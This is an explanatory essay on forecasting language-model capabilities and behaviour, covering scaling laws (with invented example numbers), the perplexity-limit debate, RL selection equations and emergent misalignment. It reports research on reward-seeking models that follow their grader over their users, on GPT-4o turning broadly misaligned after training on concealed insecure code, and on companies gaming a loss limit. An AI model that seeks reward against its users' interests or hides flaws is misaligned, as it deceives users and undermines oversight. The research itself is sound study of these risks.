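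A scaling law fitted to the losses of several runs often has the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute used in training, b is negative, and c is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The following numbers are invented.

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.76 | |

The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If each further tenfold increase in compute produces a drop 0.8 times the previous one, the later drops add up to 0.64, so the floor is 1.50. The loss at a compute of 1 is 1.00 above the floor, and six tenfold increases reduce that gap to 0.8^6, or about 0.26. The forecast for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest trial is therefore 1.76.

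Small errors in the trials have a large effect on the forecast. If the third loss had been 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same method would give a floor of 1.70 and a forecast of 1.84. On the original curve, a model needs only about a fifteenth of the planned compute to reach 1.84. Developers can reduce this problem by using more than three trials.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known early example. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The prediction, made shortly after the run started and without using any of its partial results, was very accurate.

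The method still works. Reflection's researchers trained a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active weights, and the full-size Beam model then matched the loss predicted from them. They also used the curve to judge changes to the training recipe. In the invented example, if a change lowered the loss at a compute of 100 from 2.14 to 2.12, the old recipe would need a compute of about 139 to match it, so the change would be equivalent to 39% more compute. They ignored any change equivalent to less than about 5% more compute, because the choice of random seed and test text could produce a difference that small. In the example, 5% is a difference in loss of only 0.003.

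Small runs predict a large one well only if they resemble it. Beam's training went through its code data 2.3 times on average. A trial with 1% of the tokens could easily have no repetition, which would make the data look better than it would be in the full run. Reflection's team therefore gave each trial a proportionally smaller collection of text, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would.

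### Equal loss and different replies

Two models can have the same loss and still answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a test has two questions. Model A gives the right token a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and model B does the reverse. Both have a loss of 0.92. If each question has only two possible answers, then under greedy decoding A gets only the first question right and B gets only the second.

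On a real test set, a single reply hardly affects the loss. If a model's probability for one token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average loss over a million tokens rises by about 0.000002. This is less than a thousandth of the seed noise in the invented example, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not help predict that reply.

Differences between seeds can also be systematic. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of one pretrained model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

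A forecaster could have predicted the score on the standard test to within a percentage point and still not known how a particular copy of BERT would handle sentences with the subject and object swapped, because the test contained too few of them to affect the average. BERT is small and old, and a larger model might learn to handle such sentences whatever its random seed, but the same problem can arise wherever the training data fit more than one rule.

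### From loss to task scores

People who use a model care more about whether it can write a working program than about its loss. OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This measure shows progress that a count of solved problems would hide. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts succeeds ten times as often as one that solves it once in 1,000, but if each gets a single attempt, both will usually fail.

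The forecast used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

The same report includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one, even if the person who takes it happens to win. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

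Scores on multiple-choice tests have been hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests and traced much of the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.01 and the most likely wrong option 0.005, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.03 and 0.04, so it answers incorrectly even though the probability of the right option has tripled, as a scaling law might predict.

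In a summary of the work, Schaeffer explains that larger models put more probability on both the right and the wrong options, by amounts that vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the specific wrong options will change. One possible remedy is to forecast those probabilities separately, though this takes more work than fitting one curve.

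*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results on 46 tasks. Only 39% of the tasks improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores got worse, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss, or details of the task setup, could change the trend completely. Averages over many tasks usually follow the loss more closely, partly because irregularities in single tasks cancel out. A developer can therefore have a decent forecast of a model's general ability but a poor one of whether it will manage a specific task.

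After OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The GPT-4 coding forecast is a partial exception, but it covered a single benchmark that smaller models could already partly solve. Forecasting an ability that no smaller model shows is much harder, because there are no earlier results to extrapolate from.

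### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI published the losses to support a proposal by its chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Companies could agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models.

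Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model tries tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A model learns much of how to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant during RL.

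OpenAI's models show how much this matters. The table uses figures that Kaplan cites, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The capability score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
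| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, on OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Measurement error could explain part of that flat stretch, since OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text, but GPT-5.2 was plainly far more capable than GPT-4.

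In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated the size of the effect for models with public weights. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a forecaster who looked only at perplexity would miss roughly half of the recent progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

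Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token, with tokens averaging four characters, and another has a loss of 2.4, with tokens averaging five. The second model has a lower loss per character, 0.48 compared with 0.50, even though its loss per token is higher. Reflection avoids this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also worries that a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. This would be an easy way around a limit, and it would make any forecast based on the old relationship between loss and ability unreliable.

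### Which behaviours reinforcement learning spreads

The RL stage needs a different kind of forecast, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one that uses an equation from population genetics. The forecast treats a behaviour, such as unnecessary formatting, as a trait that only some of a model's replies have. During RL, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and training reinforces each reply in proportion to how far its reward is above the group's average.

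Let π be the share of replies with the behaviour, and let g be their advantage in reward over the other replies, measured in standard deviations within the group. Replies with the behaviour are then g(1 − π) above the group's average, and the others are gπ below it. Multiplying each figure by the share of replies it applies to and adding the two effects gives the speed at which the behaviour spreads:

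change in ln(π ÷ (1 − π)) per batch ≈ 2k × g × π(1 − π)

The constant k depends on the training recipe. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and rarer if g is negative. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was.

The final share depends heavily on the starting share. If 2kg is 0.1 and the run lasts 500 batches, a behaviour that starts in 10% of replies ends up in about 97% of them. A behaviour with the same reward advantage that starts in 1% of replies reaches only about 2%, because it occurs too rarely for training to reinforce it much.

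To make a forecast, Reflection's team measured π and g from a few dozen groups of replies before RL started, and fitted k to one completed run. They used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. Using the same k, the team also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward rules, and changed the rewards based on these predictions.

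This is one of the better forecasts of behaviour made before the training that produces it. But the forecaster has to know which behaviour to measure, and the behaviour has to appear in the starting model's replies. A sample of 40 groups of 16 replies has only a 6% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies. The equation also assumes that g stays constant, but g may change if the model finds a new way to exploit the reward partway through the run.

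Researchers would also like to predict which general motives RL produces. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many kinds of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of what its users want.

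Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often narrow tricks are reinforced. Suppose a run has 1,000 batches, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced in 100 batches if there are ten kinds, but in only ten batches if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere is reinforced in all 1,000 batches in both cases, so its advantage over the trick is larger with 100 kinds.

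*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so offsetting each tenfold reduction in the starting rate requires increasing the variety by a roughly constant factor.

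Van der Weij and colleagues verified their framework on several RL pipelines and models. The prediction about variety is more specific, and the cleanest test would compare runs that differ only in how varied their tasks are.

Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or another authority wanted something else. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL and found no such effect. The two models went through different RL training, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody can yet reliably predict from a training plan whether it will produce a reward-seeker.

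### Narrow training with broad effects

In some cases the trait that matters doesn't appear in the training tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

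The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment outside programming. Both sets of training data had the same answers, so a developer who measured only how well each model had learned to write the code would have had no reason to expect the models to behave so differently.

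One explanation starts from an idea that the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls influential. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to secretly hand over flawed code, so training a model on such examples may strengthen the malicious character in all contexts. A helpful assistant would also give the same code to a teacher who asked for it.

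This explanation predicts that training on other kinds of concealed harm should have similar effects, and that these effects should disappear if the user openly requests the harm. But it doesn't give a rate, so the 20% figure would have been hard to derive in advance. Reflection's equation wouldn't have helped either, because it applies to RL, whereas GPT-4o was learning from fixed examples, and because a forecaster would have measured a starting rate of zero.

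### Deciding whether to train or release

Loss forecasts are most useful before pretraining. A developer can compare the expected improvement with the cost of the run, and can drop a change to the recipe that doesn't save compute in small trials. Forecasts would also suit a limit like the one Pachocki proposes, because a company could predict whether a planned run would cross it. In the invented example, if the run followed the same curve as the trials, a limit of 1.80 would stop it after about a quarter of its planned compute. But the slightly different trial result put the forecast at 1.84, so the run would appear to stay within the limit. A company should therefore also measure the loss during training.

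Such a limit would not control the finished model's capability, since RL can raise a model's score substantially without changing its pretraining loss. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan suggests also tracking overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research. The first two require a trained model, so they can guide the next run better than the current one.

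Forecasting behaviour before RL can take little compute compared with the training it might save. Beam's main RL run took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, while measuring a known fault in the starting model took a few dozen groups of replies. If the developer forecasts that the fault will spread, they can change the reward before training. But if the fault doesn't appear in those replies, the developer still knows little about whether it will appear later.

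By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it can run the model on realistic conversations. A correct loss forecast is then evidence that training went to plan. GPT-4o's training on insecure code also went to plan, and researchers only discovered that it had changed the model's other answers by asking the model questions.
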